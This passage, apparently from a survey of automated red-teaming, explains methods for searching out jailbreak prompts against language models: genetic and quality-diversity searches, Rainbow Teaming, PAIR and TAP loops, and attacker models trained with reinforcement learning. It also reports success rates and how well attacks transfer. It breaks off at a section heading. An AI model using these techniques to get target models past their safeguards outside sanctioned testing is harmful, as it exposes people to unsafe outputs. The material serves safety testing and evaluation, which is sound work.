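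Most of the differences in elite prompts could also be due to chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, only one of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly, with refilling a masked word producing more elite prompts per attempt than joining similar sentences. The evidence for differences in invalid attempts was much stronger, with 34 significant pairs, but these differences may depend more on what this particular model would write than on the operators themselves.

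### How well the prompts worked on other models

Shelar and Desell collected 437 different elite prompts from the ten runs and tried each of them once on six other models.

| Model | Average toxicity of replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (original target) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
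| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

Average toxicity fell by 30% to 54%, though each model still gave at least one reply scoring about 0.4 or more. The prompts had no visible advantage on models from the original target's family, although the paper's introduction and conclusion state that they transferred best within the Llama family. Llama 3.2 3B had the lowest average toxicity of all, and both Llama 3.2 models refused far more often than the others.

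The drop in average toxicity on other models probably overstates how specific the prompts were to their original target. ToxSearch scores each prompt on a single response, so some prompts probably became elites because of one unusually toxic response. The average would probably have fallen somewhat even if the same model had answered the prompts again. The paper also doesn't report how the other models answered the original, unevolved questions, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining toxicity came from the search.

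The scores were also modest to begin with. Perspective's score is roughly the estimated probability that a text is toxic, so an average of 0.34 means that the typical elite prompt drew a reply that Perspective rated as more likely harmless than toxic.

### Searching over features

The features in STELLAR's lists describe content (such as the risk category or type of restaurant), style (such as politeness or slang) and perturbations (such as missing words or fillers like "hm"). The search stores every value as a number. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 has index 1, counting from 0, and the search divides this by the number of values to get 0.25. For values without a natural order, such as cuisines, it stores the index itself.

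This encoding lets the search use standard numerical operators. These tend to produce values near the parents' values for ordered features, and they swap values or pick new ones at random for unordered features. Rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. The search also drops sentences that are too similar to earlier ones.

In the safety tests, the share of STELLAR's prompts that drew an unsafe reply ranged from 27% with GPT-5-Chat to 80% with Mistral 7B, on average 2.2 times the share for the best baseline. One baseline was ASTRAL, which works through combinations of features without learning from the results. On the restaurant assistants, where 13 features give 11.7 million combinations, the failure rate was between 24% and 39%, about 2.5 times that of the baselines. Sorokin and colleagues report that these gains were statistically significant,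 with large effect sizes. The study ran more than 234,000 tests in 24 days.

These comparisons isolate the effect of the search better than EvoTox's do because STELLAR's random baseline draws from the same features as its search, so the gap between them must come from selection. However, the language model that judged safety was imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.79 (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect).

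Finding more failures didn't always mean finding more kinds of failure. When the researchers clustered all the unsafe results by similarity, random search covered more clusters than STELLAR on four of the six targets (on Mistral 7B, 92% of clusters against 82%). STELLAR led only on GPT-5-Chat, by 98% to 96%. It rewards failures but not variety, so it tends to return to combinations that have already produced failures.

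The tests exposed nine types of failure in BMW's own assistant. An expert with seven years of testing experience considered all nine realistic and had not seen two of them before. In one of those two, small changes to a request made the system misread a place name, and in the other it showed the driver technical details meant for internal use.

### Text or features?

A search over text can find any prompt its language model can write, including kinds the tester never thought of, but the tester has less control over the search. The model may refuse, repeat itself or change the request's meaning, and the tester can't tell from the best prompts which of their many properties caused the failure.

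In a feature-based search, the tester decides in advance what can vary. Crossover and mutation always yield a usable list of features, and the results help developers find the fault by showing which combinations tend to fail. The language model can still write a request that doesn't match its list, though two experts who checked 50 restaurant requests judged 93.5% of them valid on average. As with lists of risk categories, the search can also miss anything nobody thought to list. For example, if no feature describes requests framed as fiction, the search will find them only by accident.

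The published numbers don't show which approach finds more failures, because the papers measure different things. EvoTox reports the most toxic reply in 50 tests, while STELLAR reports the share of tests that fail. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

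## How do quality-diversity methods keep many kinds of attack at once?

In a genetic search, every prompt competes with every other, so a kind of attack that scores slightly worse than the rest can die out even if it exposes a separate fault. STELLAR, for example, often found fewer kinds of failure than random search. Quality-diversity search avoids this by comparing each new prompt only with others of the same kind.

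### MAP-Elites

Most quality-diversity searches for adversarial prompts build on the MAP-Elites algorithm. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced it for problems such as finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight.

The user picks a fitness function and a few behaviour descriptors, which are features for sorting candidates, and divides each descriptor into categories or ranges. The archive is a grid with one cell per combination. The search then runs as follows:

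1. Create some random candidates, score them and place each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep only the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and alter its candidate, or combine it with another.
3. Measure the new candidate's fitness and features.
4. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

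Suppose a tester of the in-car assistant is looking for two categories of risk, recommendations with too low a rating and recommendations of closed restaurants, in three styles of request. Fitness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how badly the recommendation fails the driver. Partway through, the archive might look like this:

| | Polite | Curt | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating too low | 0.9 | empty | 0.4 |
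| Restaurant closed | empty | 0.8 | empty |

Coverage is the share of cells the search has filled, here 3/6, or 50%. The QD-score is the sum of the fitness values in the archive, here 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1.

Now suppose the search rewrites the slang request as a curt one, which draws a low-rated recommendation and scores 0.3. Its cell is empty, so the search stores it, raising coverage to 67% and the QD-score to 2.4. The next request is polite, also draws a low-rated recommendation and scores 0.7. The search discards it because the request already in its cell scores 0.9. A genetic search with room for four requests would keep the one that scored 0.7 and drop the one that scored 0.3.

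A cell can stay empty because the search failed to fill it or because it can't be filled. Mouret and Clune therefore count only the cells that can be filled. If no slang request could lead to a closed restaurant, coverage in the table would be 3/5, or 60%.

Step 2 does not use fitness, so the search spends as much effort on the cell with a fitness of 0.4 as on the one with 0.9. It also keeps returning to cells that have stopped improving, whereas the MIO algorithm shifts its search effort away from them.

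Keeping weak candidates can help a search find strong ones. In a preliminary experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns and sorted them into a grid by two features of their wiring. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid than the other three methods. Random sampling came second, ahead of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and an earlier diversity-seeking method. MAP-Elites also found the best single networks, although the ordinary algorithm optimised only for performance. The ancestors of the successful networks often came from distant parts of the grid, so a mediocre candidate in one cell can lead to an excellent one in another.

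### An earlier use in software testing

Software testers adopted MAP-Elites before red teamers did. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) used it to test a handwritten-digit classifier and a self-driving car. They describe their tool as the first to apply this kind of search to deep learning systems. One of their maps sorts images of digits by boldness and by how broken the strokes are. Fitness is the classifier's confidence in the correct digit minus its confidence in the most likely wrong digit. The search minimizes this difference, and a negative value means the classifier got the digit wrong. The score can therefore rank images even when the classifier gets them all right.

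The features came from human assessors, who labelled existing images and roads. The researchers then chose a formula to measure each feature. The formulas' correlations with the assessors' ratings were 0.90 for broken strokes, 0.67 for boldness and only 0.05 for the smoothness of digits. A map that used the smoothness formula as an axis would put images in different cells even if people saw no difference between them.

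### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Their main archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories, such as self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive. Separately, pick a destination cell, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
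2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. Send the new prompt to the target. A judge, which is another language model, compares the response with the response to the prompt already in the destination cell. The prompt with the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

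Standard MAP-Elites alters a candidate and then measures which cell it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and then has a model rewrite a prompt to fit it. It therefore needs no classifier to sort prompts, and the model can't leave out whole categories. But a prompt may not match its cell's label, because no step checks that it does.

The judge compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one, voting several times and swapping the order of the responses. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that models agree with people more often on such comparisons than on single scores. A fixed scale also has a maximum, so once a prompt scores 1, no later prompt can beat it and the search stops improving in that cell.

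The researchers ran the search three times against each target, with 2,000 iterations per run. GPT-4 judged which responses were unsafe. By that measure, about 92% of the prompts in the final archives succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Success rates were at least 90% on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

These rates count any unsafe response as a success, which is an easier goal than eliciting a particular behaviour. In another test, the researchers made ten prompts for each of 100 specific harmful behaviours and gave each prompt four tries. At least one prompt worked for 41 of the behaviours according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier, but for only seven according to the classifier that came with the list of behaviours. In a cybersecurity experiment, the automatic judge counted every prompt as a success on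 all four targets, while a human expert accepted between 80% and 94%.

The archives also depend heavily on the target model. Prompts found on Llama 3 8B worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time within four tries, but those found on Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 7B only 1% of the time. Prompts generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round.

Rainbow Teaming also benefited from using prompts in one cell as stepping stones to prompts in others. It did better than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and a version that only altered prompts within their own cells. In a harmless variant that searches for trivia questions the target gets wrong, reusing earlier questions raised coverage from 90% to 97% and average fitness from 0.79 to 0.91.

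A full grid doesn't guarantee variety, however. When the researchers removed the similarity check in step 3, the success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 92% to 99%. The search still filled all 100 cells, but it reused almost the same prompts in many of them. Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording a set of prompts shares, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

Developers can also fine-tune a target on the archive's prompts, and a later method called QDRT uses a similar grid to train attacker models.

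### Several prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the grid but lets each cell hold any number of prompts. In each iteration, it generates a batch of candidates for one cell and drops those that are too similar. A judge model then rates each response separately. A prompt's fitness is the probability that the judge gives to the word "unsafe". Every prompt with a fitness above 0.6 is added to the cell without replacing any others.

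Scoring takes far fewer evaluations than pairwise comparison once cells hold many prompts. Comparing 20 candidates with 50 stored prompts would take 1,000 comparisons, while scoring the candidates takes 20 ratings. Adding prompts without replacing old ones also avoids the problem of a fixed scale, because a cell that holds a prompt with a perfect score can still accept new ones. But this weakens the pressure to improve. The search picks parents at random, so a prompt that scores 0.61 is as likely to be a parent as one that scores 0.99.

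Dang and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 iterations on four targets, starting from six datasets. Each success rate below is the share of prompts in the archive that succeeded, given as a range across the datasets.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all prompts | RainbowPlus, best per cell | Average prompts kept by RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% | 70–76% | 82–90% | 8,100 |
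| Gemma 2 9B | 3–14% | 40–87% | 66–91% | 7,165 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29–32% | 79–87% | 90–94% | 6,370 |
| Ministral 8B | 54–64% | 87–89% | 96–97% | 10,418 |

The gap is large, but the two methods didn't have equal budgets. RainbowPlus generated 20 candidates per iteration, while Rainbow Teaming's original design generates one. On Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus kept more than ten prompts per iteration on average. Rainbow Teaming also did far worse in this comparison than in its original paper, possibly because the rewriting model had 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and the search ran for half as many iterations. Neither method was consistently faster. RainbowPlus took 10.8 hours on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 14.8 for Rainbow Teaming, but 8.4 hours on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.2.

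The larger archives may not be more varied. Dang and colleagues found similar diversity scores for both methods, about 0.84 on most targets. But for RainbowPlus they measured only the best prompt in each cell, so the diversity of the thousands of other prompts is unknown.

In a separate test on HarmBench, RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81% of goals across 12 models. It reached at least 79% on each of the ten open models, but only 29% on GPT-4o Mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano.

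### Searching over labelled strategies

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each candidate is a short list of labels, including a main strategy, an optional second strategy and a way of encoding the text. A program uses templates to turn the list into a prompt. This has the same advantages as STELLAR's feature lists.

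The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 of them, or 16.7%. That percentage may understate its success, because the templates largely determine prompt length and may make many cells impossible to fill.

A search may not be necessary with so few labels. Excluding the persona label, they allow at most 6 × 7 × 6 = 252 combinations. A run of 30 generations with 30 candidates each produces 900 prompts, enough to try every combination three times. Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if a program can step through the features directly.

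Mitra tested three older commercial models and one small open model, using a single generic request instead of specific harmful goals. The judge checks for refusal phrases and gives 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and 0.8 or 1 for compliance. The best fitness was 1.0 on Devstral-small-2, 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A manual check of 50 responses found that the judge was wrong about 12% of the time.

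The search reached a plateau on Claude, where all six strategies peaked at 0.4 and their top scores gave no basis for choosing among them. Mitra attributes this to Claude's tendency to redirect a conversation instead of refusing outright. The judge probably contributed too, since it gives every ambiguous reply the same score.

### Species instead of cells

Speciation separates kinds of attack without a fixed grid. The search groups similar prompts into species as they appear and uses the species to decide which prompts can be parents together. In the version that Shelar and Desell tested in November 2026, both parents normally come from the same species. If the best score hasn't improved for several generations, the search may draw parents from three different species. The search stops breeding from a species that has supplied parents in seven generations without improving its own best score,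 which saves search budget much as MIO's counters do.

Their study compares two ways of forming species. In leader-follower grouping, the fittest member of each species is its leader, and a new prompt joins the nearest leader if it is close enough. Otherwise it goes into a pool, where it can later found a species with another prompt. Density-based grouping links prompts that are close to each other and treats each connected chain as a species.

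Suppose the distance limit is 0.10. Prompt B is 0.08 from both A and C, but A and C are 0.15 apart. If A is the leader, the first method admits B to A's species and excludes C. The second method can put all three in one species because B is within the limit of both A and C. It can therefore group prompts that have little in common if a long chain of similar prompts connects them.

The distance measure also affects how well species match the topics of their prompts. Shelar and Desell compared embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, with a model that estimates whether each of two prompts implies the other. They first grouped 3,139 existing prompts. With density-based grouping, 1.7% of the grouped prompts ended up in a species on a different topic using embeddings, compared with 81% using the implication model.

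### Do species improve the search?

*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) added leader-follower species to ToxSearch and reported a peak toxicity of 0.73, against 0.47 without species. But each figure is the highest from any of five runs, so one lucky run could account for the gap. A follow-up with seven runs per method, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), found no significant difference, and the median peak was lower with species.

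The November study is larger, with ten runs per configuration and 2,000 evaluations per run. Llama 3.1 8B was again both target and prompt writer, and fitness was OpenAI's moderation score for illicit content. For each run, Shelar and Desell averaged the fitness of the 50 best prompts. The table gives medians over the ten runs.

| Distance and grouping | Number of species | Largest species, share of grouped prompts | Fitness of the 50 best prompts |
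|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, density-based | 55 | 21% | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader-follower | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Implication, density-based | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

Both density-based versions reached 0.80, compared with 0.60 without species, but the paper gives no interval for that gap. Its intervals for the difference between the two grouping methods both include zero. The estimated advantage of density-based grouping was 0.05 with embeddings (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with implication (−0.004 to 0.32).

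Keeping species apart may not explain the advantage over the search without species, even if that advantage is real. One of the two best configurations had almost all its grouped prompts in a single species, so it chose parents much as an ordinary genetic search would. The methods also differ in which prompts they keep. Leader-follower grouping limits each species to 25 members and excludes the surplus from breeding, while density-based grouping never removes a prompt.

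Species didn't preserve variety among the best prompts either. In every configuration, the 50 best prompts grew more alike in meaning as the search went on, and neither grouping method consistently slowed this.

The two best configurations would have looked equal to a tester who checked only fitness, but they differed in the topics they covered. Among results scoring at least 0.9, the version with embeddings had 21 species on 20 topics. The version with implication had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts were associated with a single starting prompt.

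### Does a grid find only the variety its designers named?

The main objection to grids, which also applies to STELLAR's feature lists, is that they cover only what somebody thought to include. DeepHyperion's map expands if the search finds a bolder digit than any before, but it never gains a new axis. Dang and colleagues list having to define categories by hand as one of RainbowPlus's limitations. If a search finds an attack that fits none of the categories, there is no cell to protect it. Species should do better because they form around whatever prompts appear.

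In a seven-run comparison, Shelar and Desell gave RainbowPlus, ToxSearch with species and ToxSearch without species the same starting prompts and 1,000 evaluations per run, then compared the 50 most toxic prompts from each run. RainbowPlus's grid produced a wider spread of meanings in every run than either of the other methods did in any run. Peak toxicity did not differ significantly between the methods, but ToxSearch with species made the slowest progress towards its peak.

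Species produced significantly more clusters of similar prompts than the grid, though not significantly more than ToxSearch without species. Shelar and Desell interpret this as a different form of diversity, with attacks in many distinct groups instead of one broad scatter. But the measure counts a cluster only where at least three prompts lie close together. Fifty unrelated prompts would form no clusters, so a search can score higher by producing near-duplicates.

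The grid probably had the wider spread because it gives the rewriting model a target category. RainbowPlus can reach a distant category in one step, while many of ToxSearch's operators change only a word or two. Grouping prompts into species can protect a new kind of attack once it appears, but doesn't create one. Shelar and Desell also point out that 1,000 evaluations may be too few for species to mature. The methods differ in how they write prompts as well as how they sort them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the grid.

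Speciation also depends on its designers' choices. In the November study, raising the distance limit from 0.10 to 0.20 cut the number of density-based species among the existing prompts from 167 to 20, and one species held 96% of the grouped prompts. The topics researchers could identify also depended on the 50 starting prompts. Neither study checked whether species found successful attacks outside the grid's categories, so speciation's theoretical advantage remains untested.

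## How do attacker models write adversarial prompts?

In genetic and quality-diversity searches, a language model often rewords the prompts, but a separate algorithm chooses which ones to keep and which to alter next. An attacker model makes some of these choices itself. It can be an existing model prompted to attack, with its weights unchanged, or a model whose weights are trained so that it writes successful kinds of prompt more often.

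### Refining one prompt at a time

The best-known method that only prompts the attacker is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It works as follows:

1. The attacker model reads its instructions, the goal and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a new prompt.
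2. The target replies to that prompt without seeing the earlier ones.
3. A judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal.
4. If it does, the search stops. Otherwise the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the record and returns to step 1.

The record gives the attacker more information than a fitness score could. For example, if the in-car assistant declines to suggest a restaurant because its rating is too low, the attacker can identify the rating as the obstacle and word the next request differently.

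Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops for each goal, with at most three attempts in each, so a goal took no more than 90 queries. They tested PAIR on 100 goals against models that are now old. It succeeded on 88% of the goals against Vicuna 13B and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 7B and none against Claude 2.1.

PAIR's loops are short because successes were most common on the first or second attempt, and beyond 50 attempts performance fell because the attacker began repeating itself. Much of PAIR's strength therefore comes from restarting many times. Results also varied with the attacker model. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna and GPT-3.5 on 69%, perhaps because GPT-3.5's safety training interfered.

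### Growing a tree of attempts

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR from a single chain of attempts to a tree. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which the attacker writes four variations of each current prompt. A second language model removes any that no longer ask for what the goal requires. The program sends the rest to the target, and the second model scores the replies from 1 to 10. The ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, until a reply scores 10 or ten rounds have passed.

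Mehrotra and colleagues removed the two additions one at a time, using 50 goals and GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

| Method | Goals achieved | Average queries to the target per goal |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without removing off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching raised the success rate more than removing off-topic prompts did. The version without branching did little better than PAIR, even though the researchers ran it 40 times per goal and counted the goal as achieved if any run succeeded. Removing off-topic prompts mainly saved queries. It may also have raised the success rate, since off-topic prompts can take some of the ten places from useful ones, but the difference was only six goals out of 50.

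### How local are these searches?

A local search moves from one candidate to a neighbouring one, as in the earlier example of adding powers of two to reach 42. In PAIR, a prompt's neighbours are the prompts the attacker is likely to write after reading the record. But PAIR always continues from its newest attempt, even if that attempt was worse than the one before. A single loop is therefore closer to a random walk, steered by the attacker's reading of the replies, than to hill climbing.

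TAP selects prompts by score, which makes it a beam search, a local search that keeps several candidates at once. It resembles EvoTox with ten parents instead of one, except that parents don't compete with their offspring, so the best score can fall between rounds. According to *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues, 2024), such searches can get stuck in local optima, and TAP's scores tend to jump straight from 1 to 10, leaving few intermediate scores to guide selection.

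"Local" describes both methods only loosely, because an attacker model can rewrite a whole prompt in one step. Both methods also start every goal with an empty record, so results from one goal don't help with the next.

### Learning from earlier successes

Perez and colleagues had already tried several ways to carry lessons forward from their half million generated questions.

The simplest method puts five earlier questions into the generator's prompt as examples, without changing its weights. Each question was chosen with probability proportional to e¹⁰ʳ, where r is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was thus about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1. This drew more offensive replies while keeping the questions almost as varied. Fine-tuning the generator on the successful questions worked about as well but produced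 less varied questions.

Reinforcement learning produced the highest rate of offensive replies. The generator writes new questions and receives a reward for each, and training adjusts its weights to increase that reward. Perez and colleagues started from the fine-tuned generator and used −log(1 − r) as the reward, which rises from 0.7 at r = 0.5 to 4.6 at r = 0.99. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3. In the most successful setting, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, compared with 3.7% of the original questions, but 78% of the questions in that setting contained the same word.

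### The training objective

Later trained attackers mostly share the same basic objective, which Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, write in a form close to this:

**maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)**

- x is a prompt written by the attacker, and y is the target's response to it.
- r(x, y) is the judge's score, and E is the average over the prompts the attacker writes and the responses they draw.
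- π is the attacker during training, and π(x) is its probability of writing x.
- π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the attacker from before training.
- λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker has drifted from its starting point:

**KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))**

The sum runs over all possible prompts. It is zero if the two models give every prompt the same probability, and positive otherwise.

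Suppose an attacker can write only two prompts, A, which always scores 1, and B, which always scores 0. The starting model writes each half the time, for an average score of 0.5. If training shifts the attacker to 90% A and 10% B, the average score rises to 0.9, and the divergence from the starting model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. With λ = 0.5, the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72, but with λ = 2 it falls to 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16.

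Perez and colleagues added the penalty to keep the generator from converging on a single high-scoring question. It also discourages gibberish that the judge wrongly scores highly, because the starting model would rarely write it.

There are too many possible prompts to add up the divergence over all of them, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the attacker writes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses q − log q − 1 for each token, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19.

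### Group-relative policy optimisation

A successful attack is more informative on a goal where most attacks fail than on one where nearly all succeed, so training compares each reward with the reward expected for that goal. Older methods often train a second model to predict the expected reward. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematical reasoning, instead has the attacker write several prompts for the same goal and compares each prompt's reward with the group's average.

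The result of this comparison is the advantage:

**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Suppose the attacker writes four prompts for one goal, and two succeed. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Both successes get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and both failures get −1. Training then makes the tokens of the successful prompts more likely and those of the failed prompts less likely.

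The advantages change with the number of successes in the group.

| Successes out of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Clipping limits how much one batch changes the attacker. With the common setting of 0.2, training stops using a successful prompt to raise a token's probability once that probability has risen by 20% since the batch began.

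If all four attacks fail, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero in that case, so the attacker learns nothing from the group about which prompts are better, as happens on a plateau in a search. Larger groups are less likely to fail completely. If each attack has a 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in a group of five, 48% in a group of 16 and 93% in a group of 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than other methods.

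The problem also eases as the attacker improves. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attackers with groups of 16 and a success-or-failure reward. The share of groups with mixed results rose from 39% to 89% during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead used graded rewards, with GPT-4.1 scoring both the attacker's prompt and the target's response, so two failed attacks could earn different rewards.

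### How much training adds to prompting

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared attackers before and after training, using the same instructions each time. GPT-4.1 was the target, and a separate classifier judged the final results. The table shows the share of held-out AdvBench goals on which each attacker succeeded.

| Attacker | Prompted only | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, single prompt | 15.8% | 72.5% |
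| Qwen2.5 7B, up to five turns | 27.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, single prompt | 23.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, up to five turns | 59.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B with written reasoning, single prompt | 0% | 79.1% |

The attackers with five turns are trained, and they also refine their attack as they go, because they see each reply before writing the next message. The target remembers the conversation, unlike in PAIR, so the attacker can build up to its request gradually.

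Qwen3.5 often refused the task at first, so overcoming its reluctance to help probably explains much of its gain. Reluctance doesn't explain the results for Qwen2.5 14B, because a willing attacker still has to learn what works. A version of that model with its refusals removed succeeded on 22.5% of goals with a single prompt and 52.5% with up to five turns, slightly less than the ordinary model.

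### A general-purpose attacker

Most trained attackers learn from a judge that recognises familiar kinds of harmful content, so they may be of little use for finding new kinds of failure. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that accepts any goal described in words. They used a large language model to expand each goal into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a scoring guide for the judge. The attacker, Qwen3 8B, wrote each prompt from one example and one disguise.

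The researchers trained the attacker model with GRPO in separate runs against three targets: Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B. The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output too badly formatted to contain an attack. Training goals included insults and threats. The researchers held back other goals from training, including malware and code that relies on software packages that don't exist. They then tested the attackers on Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

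| Attacker | Successful attacks, familiar goals | Successful attacks, unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted only | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best on validation tests (trained against Gemma 3 12B) | 85% | 29.4% |
| Best of those trained against Qwen3 8B | – | 37.8% |

Training helped with both kinds of goal, but much less with unfamiliar ones. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged results on the familiar goals, while detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, judged results on the unfamiliar ones. These detectors mostly check for fixed patterns. They missed malicious code in some programming languages and sometimes counted harmless partial answers as successes. On a few unfamiliar goals, every attacker scored zero because the expanded descriptions no longer matched what the detector checked for.

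The gain on unfamiliar goals is more convincing because it was measured with detectors that weren't used in training, which the attacker can't have learned to exploit. In earlier experiments that used a detector as the reward, some attackers did learn to exploit it. But each result comes from a single training run, and success on some unfamiliar goals peaked before training ended, which suggests that the attacker was starting to specialise in the familiar ones.

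### Paying per prompt or in advance

PAIR needs no training and is cheap for a few goals. Against Vicuna, a successful attack took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on average. But every new goal requires a new search. Counts of queries to the target also leave out calls to the attacker and the judge. When Zhao and colleagues counted calls to all three, PAIR averaged between 147 and 230 calls per goal across seven targets, and TAP between 413 and 586. TAP's totals were high partly because it failed on most goals in their tests, and a failed search uses its whole budget.

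Training an attacker takes a lot of compute up front. Each of Tava's runs used 36,864 training attacks on a single GPU. TAP used 22.5 queries per goal against GPT-4 Turbo, so the same number of queries would cover about 1,640 goals at that rate. The best attacker from Padmakumar and colleagues took three passes through 36,220 training prompts, with five attacks on each prompt per pass, or about 543,000 attacks in total. Each pass took roughly 15 hours on 16 GPUs, for a total of about 720 GPU-hours.

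Once the attacker is trained, writing a new single-turn prompt takes only one run of a fairly small model, and testing it takes a query to the target and a call to the judge. Training an attacker therefore suits a developer who needs many thousands of prompts, provided that the attacker doesn't keep writing the same few kinds.

An attacker model also has to keep working when the target changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against GPT-4.1. It succeeded with a single prompt on 69% to 78% of AdvBench goals against three other models, almost as often as against GPT-4.1. All three were small open models, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether an attacker trained on one model would work on a stronger successor.

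## How should a prompt search score progress, and where does it stall?

Every search method needs a score to choose which prompts to build on. Nearly every prompt fails early in a run, so the score has to rank failures as well as detect successes. The scores in use differ mainly in how they treat refusals.

| Score | Possible values | Can it rank two refused prompts? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
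| Refusal keywords | 0 or 1 | No | A list of phrases |
| Yes/no classifier | 0 or 1 | No | A trained classifier |
| Graded judge | A scale, such as 1 to 10 | Only if it separates kinds of refusal | A call to a language model for each reply |
| Moderation probability | 0 to 1 | Only if the refusals differ in wording | A moderation tool |
| Target's token probabilities | Any probability | Yes | Access to those probabilities |
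| Repeated sampling | Share of successes in k tries | Only if one of them succeeds on another try | k queries for each prompt |

Checking replies against a keyword list takes little compute, but it counts evasive and useless replies as successes. *LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmful requests to score attacks on six targets by two measures. The first measure only checked for refusal phrases. The second also required a language model to rate the reply as fulfilling the request. One attack, FlipAttack, succeeded on an average of 66.8% of requests by the first measure and 38.8% by the second.

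Moderation tools have a finer scale, but they rate how harmful a text is, not whether it answers the request. A rude refusal could score higher for toxicity than a polite answer to a dangerous question.

### A refusal works like a flag

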